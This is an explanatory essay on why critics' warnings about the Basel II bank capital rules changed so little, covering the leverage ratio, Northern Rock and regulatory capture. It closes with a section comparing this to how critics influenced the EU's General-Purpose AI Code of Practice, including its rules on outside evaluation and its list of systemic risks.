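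Donald Powell, the FDIC's chairman, compared the losses that the 26 groups expected in an average year with what their banks had lost in the past in his testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Development of the New Basel Capital Accords* (2005).

| | Annual credit losses, share of loans |
|---|---|
| Banks' estimate in QIS-4 | 1.28% |
| Actual, 2004 | 0.69% |
| Actual average, 1995–2004 | 0.55% |
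| Actual average, 1985–2004 | 0.93% |

The estimates were well above even the 20-year average, which included the banking troubles of the late 1980s. Powell concluded that the banks had been pessimistic, and that requirements would fall further once the banks used more realistic figures under Basel II.

This was a good answer to the claim that a calm economy had distorted the study, but the past was a poor guide to later losses. American banks wrote off about 2.5% of their loans in both 2009 and 2010, about twice the estimates that Powell considered cautious. His larger conclusion, that the new requirements were too low, didn't depend on the banks having been cautious. The crisis strengthened it, because home loans, which had received the largest reductions, caused many of the losses.

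### The FDIC's comparison with existing law

The FDIC insures deposits at American banks, so it pays when a bank fails without enough capital to cover its losses. It was also one of the four agencies that had to agree on the American version of Basel II. Powell could therefore set conditions for his agency's support, which no outside critic could do.

He used QIS-4 to ask whether a bank could satisfy Basel II and still break the 1991 law, which sorts banks by their leverage ratio as well as their risk-based ratios. For each of the 26 groups, FDIC staff calculated the Tier 1 capital its insured banks would need to count as "well capitalized" under the risk-based rules (6% of risk-weighted assets), then expressed that amount as a share of total assets.

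| Category in American law | Leverage ratio | Groups, existing risk weights | Groups, Basel II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well capitalised | 5% or more | 7 | 2 |
| Adequately capitalised | 4–5% | 16 | 7 |
| Undercapitalised | 3–4% | 1 | 5 |
| Significantly undercapitalised | 2–3% | 2 | 9 |
| Critically undercapitalised | Below 2% | 0 | 3 |

If they kept only that much capital, 17 of the 26 groups would fall below the 4% leverage standard under Basel II, compared with three under the existing rules. Three of the 17 could face closure, even though by Basel II's calculations they would have 25% more capital than they needed to survive a loss expected once in a thousand years. These estimates assumed that banks would keep only the minimum the rules permitted, but most kept more.

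Powell supported going ahead with Basel II only if the leverage ratio stayed. He argued that the models left out some risks, such as a sudden shortage of cash, and that no model could predict "the 100 year flood". Investors might accept less capital at a large bank, but partly because they expected the government to support it.

### When the leverage ratio takes over

To see how the two rules work together, suppose a bank has lent 70 to companies and 30 to homebuyers. Basel II cuts the risk weight on its company loans by a quarter and on its mortgages by 60%, close to the averages in QIS-4.

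| | Amount | Risk-weighted, 1988 rules | Risk-weighted, Basel II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company loans | 70 | 70 (at 100%) | 52.5 (at 75%) |
| Mortgages | 30 | 15 (at 50%) | 6 (at 20%) |
| Total | 100 | 85 | 58.5 |
| Tier 1 needed under the risk-based rule (6%) | | 5.1 | 3.5 |
| Tier 1 needed under the leverage ratio (5% of 100) | | 5 | 5 |

Under the old weights, the risk-based rule is slightly stricter than the leverage ratio, and the bank needs 5.1 of Tier 1 capital to count as well capitalised. Under Basel II the risk-based rule requires only 3.5, but the leverage ratio still requires 5, so the bank's requirement falls by 0.1 instead of 1.6. Without the leverage ratio, the bank could hold only 3.5 against the same loans, and it would lose all its Tier 1 capital if 3.5% of them defaulted with no recovery.

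### Delay, floors and a ratio that stayed

The agencies had planned to publish their rules in the summer of 2005. In April they postponed them to study the QIS-4 results, CFO reported. On 30 September they announced a slower timetable with new safeguards, while keeping the leverage ratio. A bank's risk-based requirement could fall to no less than 95% of its old level in the first year, 90% in the second and 85% in the third. After that, the bank would need its supervisor's permission to operate without a floor.

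The American rules took effect in April 2008, but regulators did not let any large bank stop running the old calculation alongside the new one until 2014. By then Congress had replaced the temporary floors with a permanent floor, so no large American bank ever used Basel II's models to bring its capital requirement for loans below the standard requirement.

Similar figures had less effect outside the United States. The Committee's next impact study found that requirements would fall by an average of 6.8% at large banks in the G10 countries, according to Investment Executive. The Committee said that supervisors would make sure banks stayed solid, and the European Union began applying Basel II on schedule in 2007 without a leverage ratio.

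Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson (2008), in *The Sub-prime Crisis*, found European banks very short of capital compared with American ones. Accounting differences exaggerate this gap, because American banks could offset many derivatives against one another and so reported fewer assets. The leverage ratio did not prevent a crisis in the United States. It did not apply to investment banks such as Lehman Brothers, and it did not count most of the assets that commercial banks had moved into separate vehicles. Citigroup met the requirement and still needed a government rescue in November 2008.

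### Northern Rock's eleven weeks

Britain had no leverage ratio when Northern Rock, its fifth-largest mortgage lender, applied to use internal ratings. The FSA approved the application on 29 June 2007. *Northern Rock* (2007), a blog post by notasheepmaybeagoat, quotes the bank's half-year results. The bank's risk-weighted assets fell overnight from £33.9 billion to £18.9 billion, a drop of 44%, because the risk weight on its mortgages fell to around 15%. The bank raised its interim dividend by 30% and planned to return another £300 million to £400 million to shareholders over three to four years.

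Northern Rock's total assets were £113.5 billion, according to the European Commission, which later examined the government's aid to the bank. Its basic capital requirement, set at 8% of risk-weighted assets, fell from £2.7 billion to £1.5 billion, or from 2.4% to 1.3% of total assets, though the FSA could require more under the second pillar. A leverage ratio of 3% would have required £3.4 billion. Blundell-Wignall and Atkinson wrote that the FSA had approved the change "knowing full well" that it would dramatically reduce the bank's capital.

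On 14 September, eleven weeks after the approval, depositors queued to withdraw their money in the first run on a British bank since Victorian times. Funding problems, rather than the new capital rules, brought the bank down. The National Audit Office's *The nationalisation of Northern Rock* (2009) explains that the bank's growth depended on borrowing well beyond what savers had deposited. The Irish Times' *Northern Rock ups dividend 30%* had reported in July that the bank raised more than 70% of its funds from investors and other banks in wholesale markets, compared with about half at its rival HBOS. When those markets froze in August, Northern Rock could not replace the money. Parliament's Treasury Committee's *Fifth Report* blamed the directors for a "reckless business model" and the FSA for failing to supervise the bank.

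The extra dividend cannot have caused Northern Rock's failure, because the bank cancelled it in September, before it was due on 26 October. But the prospect of lower requirements may have encouraged the bank to grow. In the first half of 2007 it accounted for 18.9% of Britain's net mortgage lending. More capital might also have reassured its lenders, though it would not have given the bank cash to repay them. Basel II set no international minimum for cash or easily sold assets, and a leverage ratio would not have set one either.

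The episode is therefore better evidence of how the model was approved than of what caused the run. The supervisor accepted a 44% reduction at a fast-growing bank, and the bank immediately planned to pay out much of the benefit. In 2010 the FSA fined three of the bank's former executives over mortgage arrears it had understated in early 2007.

### The case against ignoring risk

The oldest argument against a leverage ratio is that it encourages banks to take more risk. The bank in the example has 58.5 of risk-weighted assets, but the 5 of capital it needs under the leverage ratio is enough to support about 83. If it replaced all its mortgages with company loans weighted at 100%, its risk-weighted assets would rise to 82.5, and it would still need only 5 of capital. The bank has a reason to make the exchange if the new loans pay more interest. The Committee had chosen risk weights in 1988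 because of this same incentive.

Kaufman and his co-authors had conceded that it was "not obvious" that one inaccurate weight would distort lending less than several. They also described how a bank could sell its consumer loans to a trust and promise to cover the first 10% of losses, keeping nearly all the risk but needing only a tenth of the capital. They proposed combining a high ratio with early intervention and subordinated debt, so that the bank's creditors would charge for risks the ratio did not measure.

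American regulators instead kept both kinds of capital rule, so a bank can take more risk without more capital only until the risk-based rule becomes the stricter one. The economists Jonathan Acosta-Smith, Michael Grill and Jan Hannes Lang later studied European banks that had to increase their leverage ratios. The banks moved towards riskier assets, but only slightly, and the additional capital more than made up for the added risk.

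A leverage ratio can also discourage useful business that is large but safe, such as trading government bonds. In April 2020, when the bond market was under strain, the Federal Reserve temporarily excluded American government bonds and banks' deposits at the central bank from one version of the ratio.

### From American exception to international rule

Powell's successor, Sheila Bair, proposed an international leverage ratio at a conference of bank supervisors in Mexico in October 2006, but got little support. The crisis changed opinion. *Banking Crisis*, a report by the British parliament's Treasury Committee, concluded that the Basel rules had failed to prevent the crisis and had perhaps made it worse by distracting leading experts. The committee wanted a leverage ratio alongside the risk-based rules.

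The Basel Committee included a leverage ratio in Basel III in December 2010. A bank needs Tier 1 capital of at least 3% of its total exposure, which counts guarantees and other commitments as well as assets. Banks began to publish their ratios in 2015, and the Committee made the 3% a minimum from 2018. The European Union did the same in June 2021.

The international ratio of 3% is much lower than the 10% that the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee wanted, although the committee's figure included subordinated debt. Basel III also requires Tier 1 capital of at least 6% of risk-weighted assets, before buffers, so the 3% ratio is stricter only when a bank's average risk weight is below 50%. It would not raise the requirement for the bank in the example, whose average is 58.5%. Northern Rock, with an average of about 17%, would have needed about three times as much Tier 1 capital under the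 3% ratio as under the 6% rule.

The United States set a higher leverage ratio for its largest banks, and for some of them it became stricter than the risk-based capital requirement. In November 2025 American regulators reduced it, arguing that it should be a backstop and that it had discouraged banks from dealing in government bonds.

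## Why the warnings changed so little

The FDIC prevailed on the American leverage ratio in 2005, but the academics who wrote to the Committee in 2001 waited nearly a decade for the first rules that resembled what they had asked for. Political scientists, former officials and the critics themselves have offered five explanations for why the warnings changed so little. Large banks may have steered the rules. Supervisors may have thought about risk in a way that could not accommodate the warnings. Bargaining between countries may have made the draft too hard to reopen. The critics may have given officials too little that they could use. Finally, the regulators may have been largely right.

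The Committee met in private and published no record of who attended or what they discussed. The changes it made, the reasons it gave and what former members later told researchers are well documented, but claims about what it ignored are mostly inferences from its silence.

### The banks that arrived first

Regulatory capture means that regulated firms steer the regulator towards their own interests. The political scientist Lall (2012) gives the most developed version of this explanation in *From failure to failure*, arguing that the large banks owed their influence to timing. A complicated rule takes years to write, and changing course gets harder as officials and firms commit to the early choices. Whoever shapes the first draft therefore has the most influence, and those who know what the regulators are planning get there first. Timing matters less if a parliament seriously examines the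 result, because latecomers can then still block it, but Lall thinks capital rules are too technical for parliaments to examine this way.

The Institute of International Finance (IIF), the large banks' association, knew the Committee well. Peter Cooke, who chaired the Committee from 1977 to 1988, was one of the IIF's founders. In March 1995 Tommaso Padoa-Schioppa, then chairman, met the IIF's managing director, Charles Dallara, at a social occasion, and they agreed to start confidential talks between banks and supervisors. William McDonough, who chaired most of the work on Basel II, was another friend of Dallara's. Lall traces how the IRB approach grew:

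- November 1997: the IIF asks the Committee to give more recognition to banks' own risk measures
- September 1998: Bank of England economists see "significant hurdles" to using internal ratings
- June 1999: the first proposal spends a few paragraphs on the idea
- February 2000: the IIF publishes a report defending banks' credit risk models
- Mid-2000: every Committee member now accepts internal ratings, according to McDonough, and a working group begins informal work with the IIF
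- January 2001: the second proposal sets out the approach in detail

Small banks noticed the approach only at the last step. Christopher Cole, from an association of American community banks, told Lall that by then it was "already set in stone". In 2002 five large developing countries complained at a closed meeting in Cape Town that the rules would favour big banks. An observer from the International Monetary Fund (IMF) recalled that McDonough accused them of trying to "derail the whole process".

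The banks also won large reductions on securitisation. The 1999 proposal gave top-rated securities a risk weight of 20%, which required banks to hold capital equal to 1.6% of the securities' value. After lobbying by the IIF and a European securitisation group, the 2004 text cut the weight to 7% for banks using internal ratings, reducing the requirement to 0.56%. In September 2001 the Committee dropped a planned charge for the risks of credit derivatives after the derivatives industry's association objected. A former Committee member from the FDIC later told Lall that the Committee had gone too far in reducing capital for trading, but that "in good times, it's hard to go against the banks".

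This is strong evidence that the banks had access and often got what they wanted, but weaker evidence that the access produced the result. The Committee published its proposal to accept VaR models in April 1995, only a month after Padoa-Schioppa and Dallara agreed to talk. The proposal was 55 pages long and reported a test of banks' models, so work on it must have begun before they agreed. The IIF had lobbied for VaR since 1993 and may well have persuaded the Committee, but the private talks can hardly have done so.

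The IIF also got less than it wanted on loans. It had asked the Committee to recognise banks' credit risk models, but under the IRB approach banks supplied only the inputs and regulators set the formula. Some groups that arrived late did win changes. The requirements for all but the safest company loans fell between the 2001 draft and the final text, and German small businesses were among those pressing for reductions. Lall writes that the methods for credit risk changed little over this period, but that is true only of their structure.

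Lall interviewed most of the former members in the winter of 2008–09, when they had good reason to say that the banks had misled them. He also states that nobody on the Committee questioned the use of VaR in 1999, but the Committee left no public record of its discussions, so he is inferring this from the absence of recorded objections.

### How often the banks got their way

Young (2012), in *Transnational regulatory capture*, rebutted the capture argument in the same journal issue as Lall's article, using archives and interviews with participants in the negotiations. He agreed that lobbyists had unprecedented access to the Committee, but found that access often failed to bring influence. Where lobbyists did have influence, they sometimes made the rules stricter. Young's earlier thesis suggests one likely reason, disagreement among businesses, which strongly affected whether a campaign succeeded.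 American banks, for example, objected to the operational risk charge partly because it would not apply to the securities firms they competed with.

Goldbach tried to measure influence in a study published in 2015. He compared the positions of nine actors, such as national regulators and groups of banks, with the content of Basel II. An actor scored a success when the agreement included something it had supported. It scored a failure when the agreement left out something it had promoted or included something it had openly opposed. These are the results for the three most active:

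| Actor | Successes | Failures | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Committee itself | 28 | 17 | 62% |
| Transnational banks | 17 | 26 | 40% |
| American regulators | 18 | 18 | 50% |

The banks succeeded on 17 issues and failed on 26, which is hard to reconcile with simple regulatory capture. But the count gives every issue the same weight, and the successes may have mattered more to the banks than the failures. Banks may also have asked for more than they expected to get. The Committee's own score is partly circular, because it wrote the agreement.

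Regulators had their own reasons for bringing the banks in. Wann (2010), in *Global financial governance and the question of influence*, describes an exchange in which regulators seek private expertise for their own policy needs and firms provide it to influence the outcome. Only the banks had the data to calibrate the new formula. A trade press column, *Basel II through the eyes of Rousseau*, remarked that regulators in many countries had never before consulted the industry when drafting rules. Supervisors may also become lenient without any lobbying. Enria and Duarte Neves (2025), in *Andrea Enria and Pedro Duarte Neves in conversation with Charles Goodhart*, record Goodhart's view that authorities, too, adjust matters to appear to have met their targets. Enria, formerly the euro area's chief bank supervisor, gave lax supervision of internal models as an example.

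Lobbying better explains why capital requirements fell than why the Committee disregarded arguments for changes that would have cost the banks little. Replacing VaR with expected shortfall at a suitable confidence level would have changed the requirement only modestly, yet the Committee took eleven years to propose it. The IIF presumably didn't find the warning about shared risk limits very threatening either, since it gave Persaud's essay on the subject first prize.

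### Supervising one bank at a time

Another explanation is that supervisors did not see the warnings as relevant to their work. Their job was to keep each bank sound, and they assumed that a system of sound banks would be sound. They also thought a rule was safer if it followed risk more closely. A supervisor with these beliefs could accept that banks selling together would push prices down and still see no fault in the rule for a single bank.

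Goodhart described the problem to a parliamentary inquiry on 13 January 2009 (UK Parliament, *Examination of Witnesses (Questions 680-699)*, 2009). A bank that is short of capital sensibly cuts its lending, he said, but if every bank does so, the economy suffers badly. He called Basel II the best approach he knew for controlling an individual bank's risks, but "totally and completely insufficient" because it did not deal with the system as a whole. In *Procyclicality and financial regulation*, an article written during the crisis, he blamed market-price accounting and the focus on individual banks for making regulation procyclical. He also told Parliament that regulators had neglected banks' supplies of cash because they believed wholesale markets would always lend to a bank with enough capital.

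This explanation fits the public replies of the time. For example, Roger Ferguson answered the warning about shared models by describing how individual banks calculated VaR. But the Committee had access to the wider view, even though its rules did not include it. The BIS, which housed the Committee, had used the word "macroprudential" since the late 1970s for regulation of the financial system as a whole, and its head, Andrew Crockett, argued for the approach in 2000. Patricia Jackson, a Bank of England official who sat on the Committee, co-wrote the 2002 study of how capital requirements would move in a recession.

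In 2009 Goodhart told the inquiry that there had been "loads of warning signals", particularly from the BIS, but that officials lacked both the instruments and the will to act. A member of parliament asked whether those in charge had failed to see the problem, failed to warn people effectively or lacked the courage to stop the boom. Goodhart answered, "Basically the last." The economist Willem Buiter, who testified beside him, thought that in a boom the financial sector captures regulators and politicians everywhere, because nobody argues with success. Buiter's explanation fits the years from 2004 to 2006 better than 2001, when the American economy was in recession for most of the year.

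Opinion changed quickly once the crisis came. Baker, in *The Bankers' Paradox*, calls the change an "insiders' coup d'etat", in which central bankers who already held macroprudential views won over their own institutions. Policymakers also said the LSE had played a prominent part. In the summer of 2008 Goodhart, Persaud and the economist John Eatwell briefed Adair Turner, who was about to take over the FSA and became one of the most forceful advocates of the macroprudential approach. G20 leaders endorsed it in 2009, and the countercyclical buffer followed in December 2010.

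The theory had hardly changed between 2001 and 2009, and some of the same people were making the case, which supports the view that accepted ideas had been the obstacle. But the crisis had also made voters angry with banks, and heads of government were now giving the Committee instructions and deadlines. Nobody can separate the effect of the new ideas from that of the political pressure.

Scholars also disagree about how much changed. ODI's *Book Launch Taming the Cycles of Finance*, a set of slides from a London think tank, lists some who see the macroprudential turn as rhetoric or symbolic politics and one who thinks the financial industry's power gutted it. Lall is also sceptical, arguing that the banks regained control of the negotiations in 2010, once the details were back with the Committee. Commain (2022), in a doctoral thesis, accepts that the banks won important concessions but points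 out that Basel III also included demanding new tools they had strongly opposed. Later events favour Commain. In 2012 Lall counted the leverage ratio and the extra requirement for the largest banks as victories for the industry because neither was then binding, but both have since become so.

### One text for thirteen countries

Until 2009 the Committee's members came from thirteen countries, and their decisions had to be unanimous. Each part of the draft was a compromise, so a change that satisfied one country could reopen a settlement with another. In a second article, *Timing as a source of regulatory influence*, Lall emphasises the effort that went into drafting. The second proposal took years of technical work, and by 2001 officials did not want to discard it. He uses the same argument to explain why VaR survived an IMF report of December 1998, which found that the models gave too little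 weight to extreme market events.

The agreement's purpose also limited what members could accept. Goodhart told Enria and Duarte Neves that Britain and the United States had started the first Basel agreement partly to protect their banks from Japanese competitors that held less capital. The kind of exemptions Persaud wanted did not fit well with that purpose.

The Committee had failed to agree on a good idea before. In the 1980s it tried to set a minimum for cash and easily sold assets alongside the one for capital. According to Goodhart's evidence to the UK Parliament, the effort ran into difficulties and the Committee dropped it. By 2007 British banks held very little government debt that they could sell quickly. The difficulty of bargaining within the Committee is enough to explain this failure without lobbying or academic disputes, although banks presumably did not object to the outcome.

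However, the Committee did reopen Basel II several times, and it changed the treatment of expected losses after the third draft. Jacques Pézier, an academic at the University of Reading, had questioned that treatment, according to *Academic voices dissatisfaction with Basel II*, but large banks had also demanded the change.

Lall's theory and the bargaining explanation both predict that a draft becomes harder to change over time. Lall's theory attributes influence to early access, which implies that all latecomers should fail. Under the bargaining explanation, a latecomer can still succeed with the backing of a government, because that government can refuse to sign. The German small businesses fit the bargaining explanation. Goldbach likewise found that American interests could enter late and still do well if they raised a "national fire alarm", because the Committee needed the United States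 to agree. Pagliari and Young, in *Leveraged Interests*, criticize research on financial lobbying for neglecting groups other than the regulated firms. In Germany such groups had more success than the developing countries at Cape Town, which had no seat on the Committee.

The academics had no government behind them and no seat on the Basel Committee. Several had excellent connections, especially Goodhart, who had spent 17 years on the Bank of England's staff, but they could not veto the rules.

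### What the critics gave officials to work with

The 2001 response contained no draft rule and no estimate of how much more likely Basel II would make a crisis. The first large estimates of how far capital requirements would rise in a recession appeared in 2002, after the Committee had flattened its formula.

The critics also wanted different things. The Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee wanted to abolish risk weights, while Daníelsson and colleagues welcomed more sensitive ones, and Milne, like Kashyap and Stein, had another plan. In *Letter to the editor*, the consultants Garside and Pedersen thought that most critics concentrated too much on the formulas and neglected supervision and disclosure. Officials who read these critics could reasonably conclude that the experts had not agreed on an alternative.

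Some warnings went to institutions that could not change the rules. In *Basel global bank regulations* (2016), a blog post, a former executive director of the World Bank recalls warning in April 2003 that relying on a few rating agencies would create systemic risk. The writer wonders whether people ignored this because it came from outside a "mutual admiration network of experts". But the warning was part of a comment on the World Bank's strategy, and the World Bank does not write capital rules.

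Better drafting would probably not have been enough to change the rules. Expected shortfall, Kashyap and Stein's adjustable requirement and the pre-commitment scheme were all worked out in some detail, but the Committee adopted none of them before the crisis. *An Academic Response to Basel 3.5*, which Embrechts co-wrote, later argued that academics can influence regulation when their work is "well-documented, properly researched and effectively communicated". It called the 2001 response "spot on" and credited the Committee's 2012 proposals with remedying some of the problems that response had raised. On this view, good academic work did influence regulation, but only eleven years later, after a financial crisis.

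Asking for figures may also set a standard that no critic of bank regulation can meet. Goodhart explained the difficulty in his 2025 conversation with Enria and Duarte Neves. Tighter rules slow lending at once, while their benefit is a crisis that does not happen. Crises are so rare that nobody can measure the right balance, and as the last one fades from memory, more people conclude that the rules are too strict.

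### The regulators' defence

Regulators had a serious case for Basel II, since the old rules were widely known to be bad. The trade press article *Basel Agonistes* suggested that Basel II might look appealing only beside the 1988 agreement, but that was the comparison the Committee had to make. The Committee had also read more than 250 comments and acted on many of them. Hardly any bank had used the new rules for long when the crisis came.

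Klaas Knot, a Dutch central banker who chaired the Committee's group on risk models, made this defence in early 2008. Wood's *Basel II backlash* quotes him as saying that "this crisis took place under the old Accord" and that the criticism came mainly from a "small band of outsiders". Knot believed that Basel II would have made the crisis less severe. Under the old rules, a bank needed no capital for a promise to lend to an off-balance-sheet vehicle in an emergency. The German bank Sachsen LB had made far more of these promises than it could keep. Basel II required capital for such promises even before the vehicle borrowed. Knot added that better disclosure would have shown investors which vehicles owned risky mortgages. He also pointed to built-in stabilisers, such as stress tests and estimates of losses in a downturn.

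The dates support Knot's argument more strongly for loans than for trading, because banks were already using VaR models for trading and Basel II kept them. Banks also began to adapt before the rules applied. Goldbach argues that Basel II spread during the negotiations, well before the Committee adopted the final text. The effects of that preparation are hard to measure, so the critics cannot use them as proof either.

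It is equally uncertain whether Basel II would have softened the crisis. Its charge for emergency lending would have helped, but for banks using internal ratings, the final text could have cut the capital required against top-rated mortgage securities to about a third of what American banks then needed. Losses on these securities were central to the crisis.

The critics Wood interviewed disagreed about what had gone wrong. Persaud compared bank regulation to squeezing a tube of toothpaste with the top still on, because capital rules had pushed risk out of the banks and towards investors less able to bear it. Pierre Cailleteau, an economist at Moody's, replied that so far the banks were the ones losing money. Knot agreed that much of the risk had only moved from one bank to another, and blamed the old rules for requiring less capital when a bank held the risk for trading.

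Goodhart repeated the warning about booms and recessions. Andrew Kuritzkes, a consultant, objected that most banks had entered the crisis with capital well above the minimum. He complained instead that complying with the rules had distracted risk managers from dangers the rules did not cover, such as running out of cash. Parliament's Treasury Committee later made a similar criticism.

The Committee acted on comments in general, but much less clearly on those from academics. The academics could welcome the smaller operational risk charge and the flatter formula, but banks wanted both changes too. The clearest response before the crisis to an academic warning was the July 2002 advice on stress tests.

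### The warnings compared

The table lists the main warnings alongside two others that a member of the Committee supported. "None known" means that no member publicly took up the proposed remedy before the crisis, though members may have supported it privately.

| Warning | Figures | Workable alternative | Ally with a vote | Banks' interest | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared models deepen crashes (2001) | Simulations only | A sketch | None known | Against | No direct rule; Britain tested the whole system by 2024 |
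| Capital rules amplify the cycle (2001) | From 2002 | From 2004 | None known | Mixed | Stress tests in 2002, buffer in 2010 |
| VaR overlooks the largest losses (2001) | Yes | Yes | None known | Slightly against | Expected shortfall adopted in 2016, little used |
| Banks will understate risk (2001–07) | Few | By 2007 | None known | Against | Leverage ratio in 2010, floor on models in 2017 |
| Nobody can model operational risk (2001) | Few | A plain add-on | None known | For a lower charge | Charge cut in 2001, models dropped in 2017 |
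| Credit ratings are unreliable (2001) | Some | Partial | None known | Mixed | Kept in 2004, removed from American rules after 2010 |
| Banks need 10% capital, partly as subordinated debt (2000) | Yes | Yes | None known | Against | Never adopted |
| Basel II will cut capital too far (FDIC, 2005) | Yes | Yes | FDIC | Against | Leverage ratio kept in the United States |
| Loans to small firms will cost too much (German business, 2001) | Unclear | Lower requirements | Germany | For | Requirements lowered by 2004 |

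Critics got most of what they asked for within a few years in the two cases where they had a known ally, and the FDIC did so against the banks' interest. The figures from QIS-4 strengthened its case, but the American rules also needed its signature. Figures and a workable alternative were not enough for the critics of VaR or the Shadow Financial Regulatory Committee. Regulators' quickest concession to critics without a known ally was to lower the operational risk charge, which banks also wanted.

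This pattern is only suggestive, because four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways and there are only nine warnings. The FDIC also had an easier task than the academics because it wanted to keep an existing rule in one country. A good argument may attract allies, in which case having an ally is not a separate cause of success. Counting private allies could also change the pattern, since Jackson's study shows that at least one member took the danger to the business cycle seriously.

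Hindsight also distorts the comparison. People remember the warnings of 2001 because a crisis followed. Without the crisis, the LSE response would be just one of 259 letters. Even that letter contained some bad advice, notably on whether operational risk needed any capital.

Alarming predictions about capital rules are common, and many come from banks. In 2010 the French bank BNP Paribas said that the Basel III proposals would cause either two years of deep recession or four years of zero growth in Europe. The IIF predicted that raising requirements by two percentage points would reduce output in the euro area, the United States and Japan by 3.1% by 2015 and destroy more than nine million jobs. The Committee and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, put the loss of output at 0.38% over five years. Nobody now cites the banks' forecasts as warnings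 that regulators should have heeded. To learn how well the Committee judged warnings, a researcher would have to read all the letters of 2001 and count how often it acted on those whose predictions came true and on those whose predictions failed.

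## How critics were heard in drafting the European code for advanced AI

The European Union held a similar consultation in 2024 and 2025. Its Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since August 2024, makes companies assess the dangers of their own most capable AI models but gives few details of how. The European Commission, the EU's executive, had independent experts write the details into a code of practice for general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many kinds of task, such as those behind ChatGPT. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice is voluntary. Developers that sign it can show that they obey the act by following it, while others have to show this in some other way.

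### What the safety chapter requires

Two of the code's three chapters deal with transparency and copyright. The third, the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with "systemic risk", the act's term for large-scale dangers from the most advanced capabilities. The act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The drafters assumed about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow these rules.

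Before releasing such a model, a developer lists the risks, tests the model for them, and estimates how likely and severe the harm would be. It measures the model against tiers it defined itself. For biological weapons, one tier might cover models that can only explain textbook biology, and a higher tier might cover models that could guide a novice through making a pathogen. The developer then decides whether the risk is acceptable, leaving a safety margin. If it is not, the developer must hold the model back or add safeguards and repeat the assessment.

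The developer sends its reasoning to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, normally by the day of release. The developer does not need the office's approval to go ahead. It sets its own tiers and safety margin but must justify them.

### Thirteen drafters and a thousand participants

The AI Office appointed 13 chairs and vice-chairs, choosing people with relevant expertise and no financial interest in the outcome. Nine of them wrote the safety chapter. The chairs of their three working groups were Matthias Samwald, an AI researcher in Vienna; Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI; and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament.

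Nearly 1,000 people joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024, according to the European Commission's official account, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. An initial consultation had already drawn 427 submissions. The drafters then published three drafts for comment.

| Version | Published | Comments due | Days to comment | Commitments on systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First draft | 14 November 2024 | 28 November | 14 | 17 |
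| Second draft | 19 December 2024 | 15 January 2025 | 27 | 19 |
| Third draft | 11 March 2025 | 30 March | 19 | 16 |
| Final text | 10 July 2025 | – | – | 10 |

The number of commitments fell partly because much of the detail moved into appendices. But the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also dropped the performance indicators, which would have given the AI Office specific ways to test whether a developer had kept each commitment.

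Participants sent more than 1,600 responses to the three drafts, according to a closing message that CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, posted online. The Commission published the drafts and the number of responses, but apparently not the responses themselves. The drafters explained their general approach at the start of each draft and did not answer comments one by one. They warned readers in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) not to take unchanged passages as final, because "we simply may not have addressed these aspects yet", so a critic whose suggestion was missing from the draft could not tell whether the drafters had rejected it or not yet considered it.

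### Outside evaluation

Academics asked for outside checks on developers before the drafting began. Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommended that regulators and third parties closely oversee how developers apply broad safety principles, partly because developers' incentives differ from the public interest. Markus Anderljung then became a vice-chair of the group that drafted the code's rules on governance.

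The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) committed developers to "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment", for example by the AI Office and suitable third parties. The drafters did not say how much testing would be sufficient, and they asked readers when such testing might be "counterproductive or unnecessary". A participant from a non-profit organisation later said that technology companies, which the participant did not name, had pushed back against external evaluation, though much less than against the copyright rules.

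The requirement survived. Under the final text, developers "will ensure that adequately qualified independent external evaluators conduct model evaluations", with two exceptions:

- The model is as safe as, or safer than, one that has already been through the process or was on the market before the code appeared.
- The developer has looked for qualified evaluators early enough, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and has failed to appoint any.

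The first exception should seldom apply to a new flagship model. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the older one on tests of general and dangerous capabilities, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and a flagship normally scores higher. The second exception is more worrying, because few organisations can do this work and the developer judges who is qualified. A developer that uses it must explain its decision to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty in its own assessment.

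In other respects the final text is stronger than the first draft. Developers must give evaluators adequate time, typically at least 20 business days, and, where appropriate, access to a version of the model with most of its safeguards removed. After release, they must also give some independent evaluators free access. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally may not delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* welcomed the requirement as an answer to longstanding concerns.

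However, the developer still chooses its evaluators. The first draft also suggested that outside experts might review a company's whole safety framework, the document stating which risks the company tests for and how it will respond. The final requirement covers only tests of the model.

### The list of risks

Critics had less success in influencing which risks developers must assess. The first draft named six risks that every signatory would treat as systemic, including "large-scale illegal discrimination", and let developers add others. The second draft introduced a weaker category of additional risks to consider.

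Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation by two campaign groups, reports that Google and Microsoft used identical words in confidential papers to EU governments to argue that discrimination should move to the optional category. The third draft moved it there, so developers would have to consider it only if they could reasonably foresee the risk and if it was specific to the model's most advanced capabilities.

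This is good evidence that the two companies coordinated and got what they asked for. It does not prove they caused the change, because the drafters had a legal reason to make it. The act defines systemic risk as risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, and much weaker models can discriminate too. But the same definition mentions harm to fundamental rights, so the law also supported the critics.

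Current and former members of the European Parliament, which had helped write the act, protested to Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible. According to ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025), they called the narrowing of the rules "dangerous, undemocratic". Civil society groups objected that preventing privacy violations and child sexual abuse material had also become voluntary.

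The final text went part of the way back.

| Risk | First draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Must assess | Must assess |
| Cyberattacks | Must assess | Must assess |
| Loss of human control | Must assess | Must assess |
| Manipulation of people on a large scale | Must assess | Must assess |
| AI that speeds up AI research | Must assess | Partly included in loss of control |
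| Large-scale discrimination | Must assess | Must consider |
| Privacy, the environment | May add | Must consider |
| Child sexual abuse material | Open question | Must consider |

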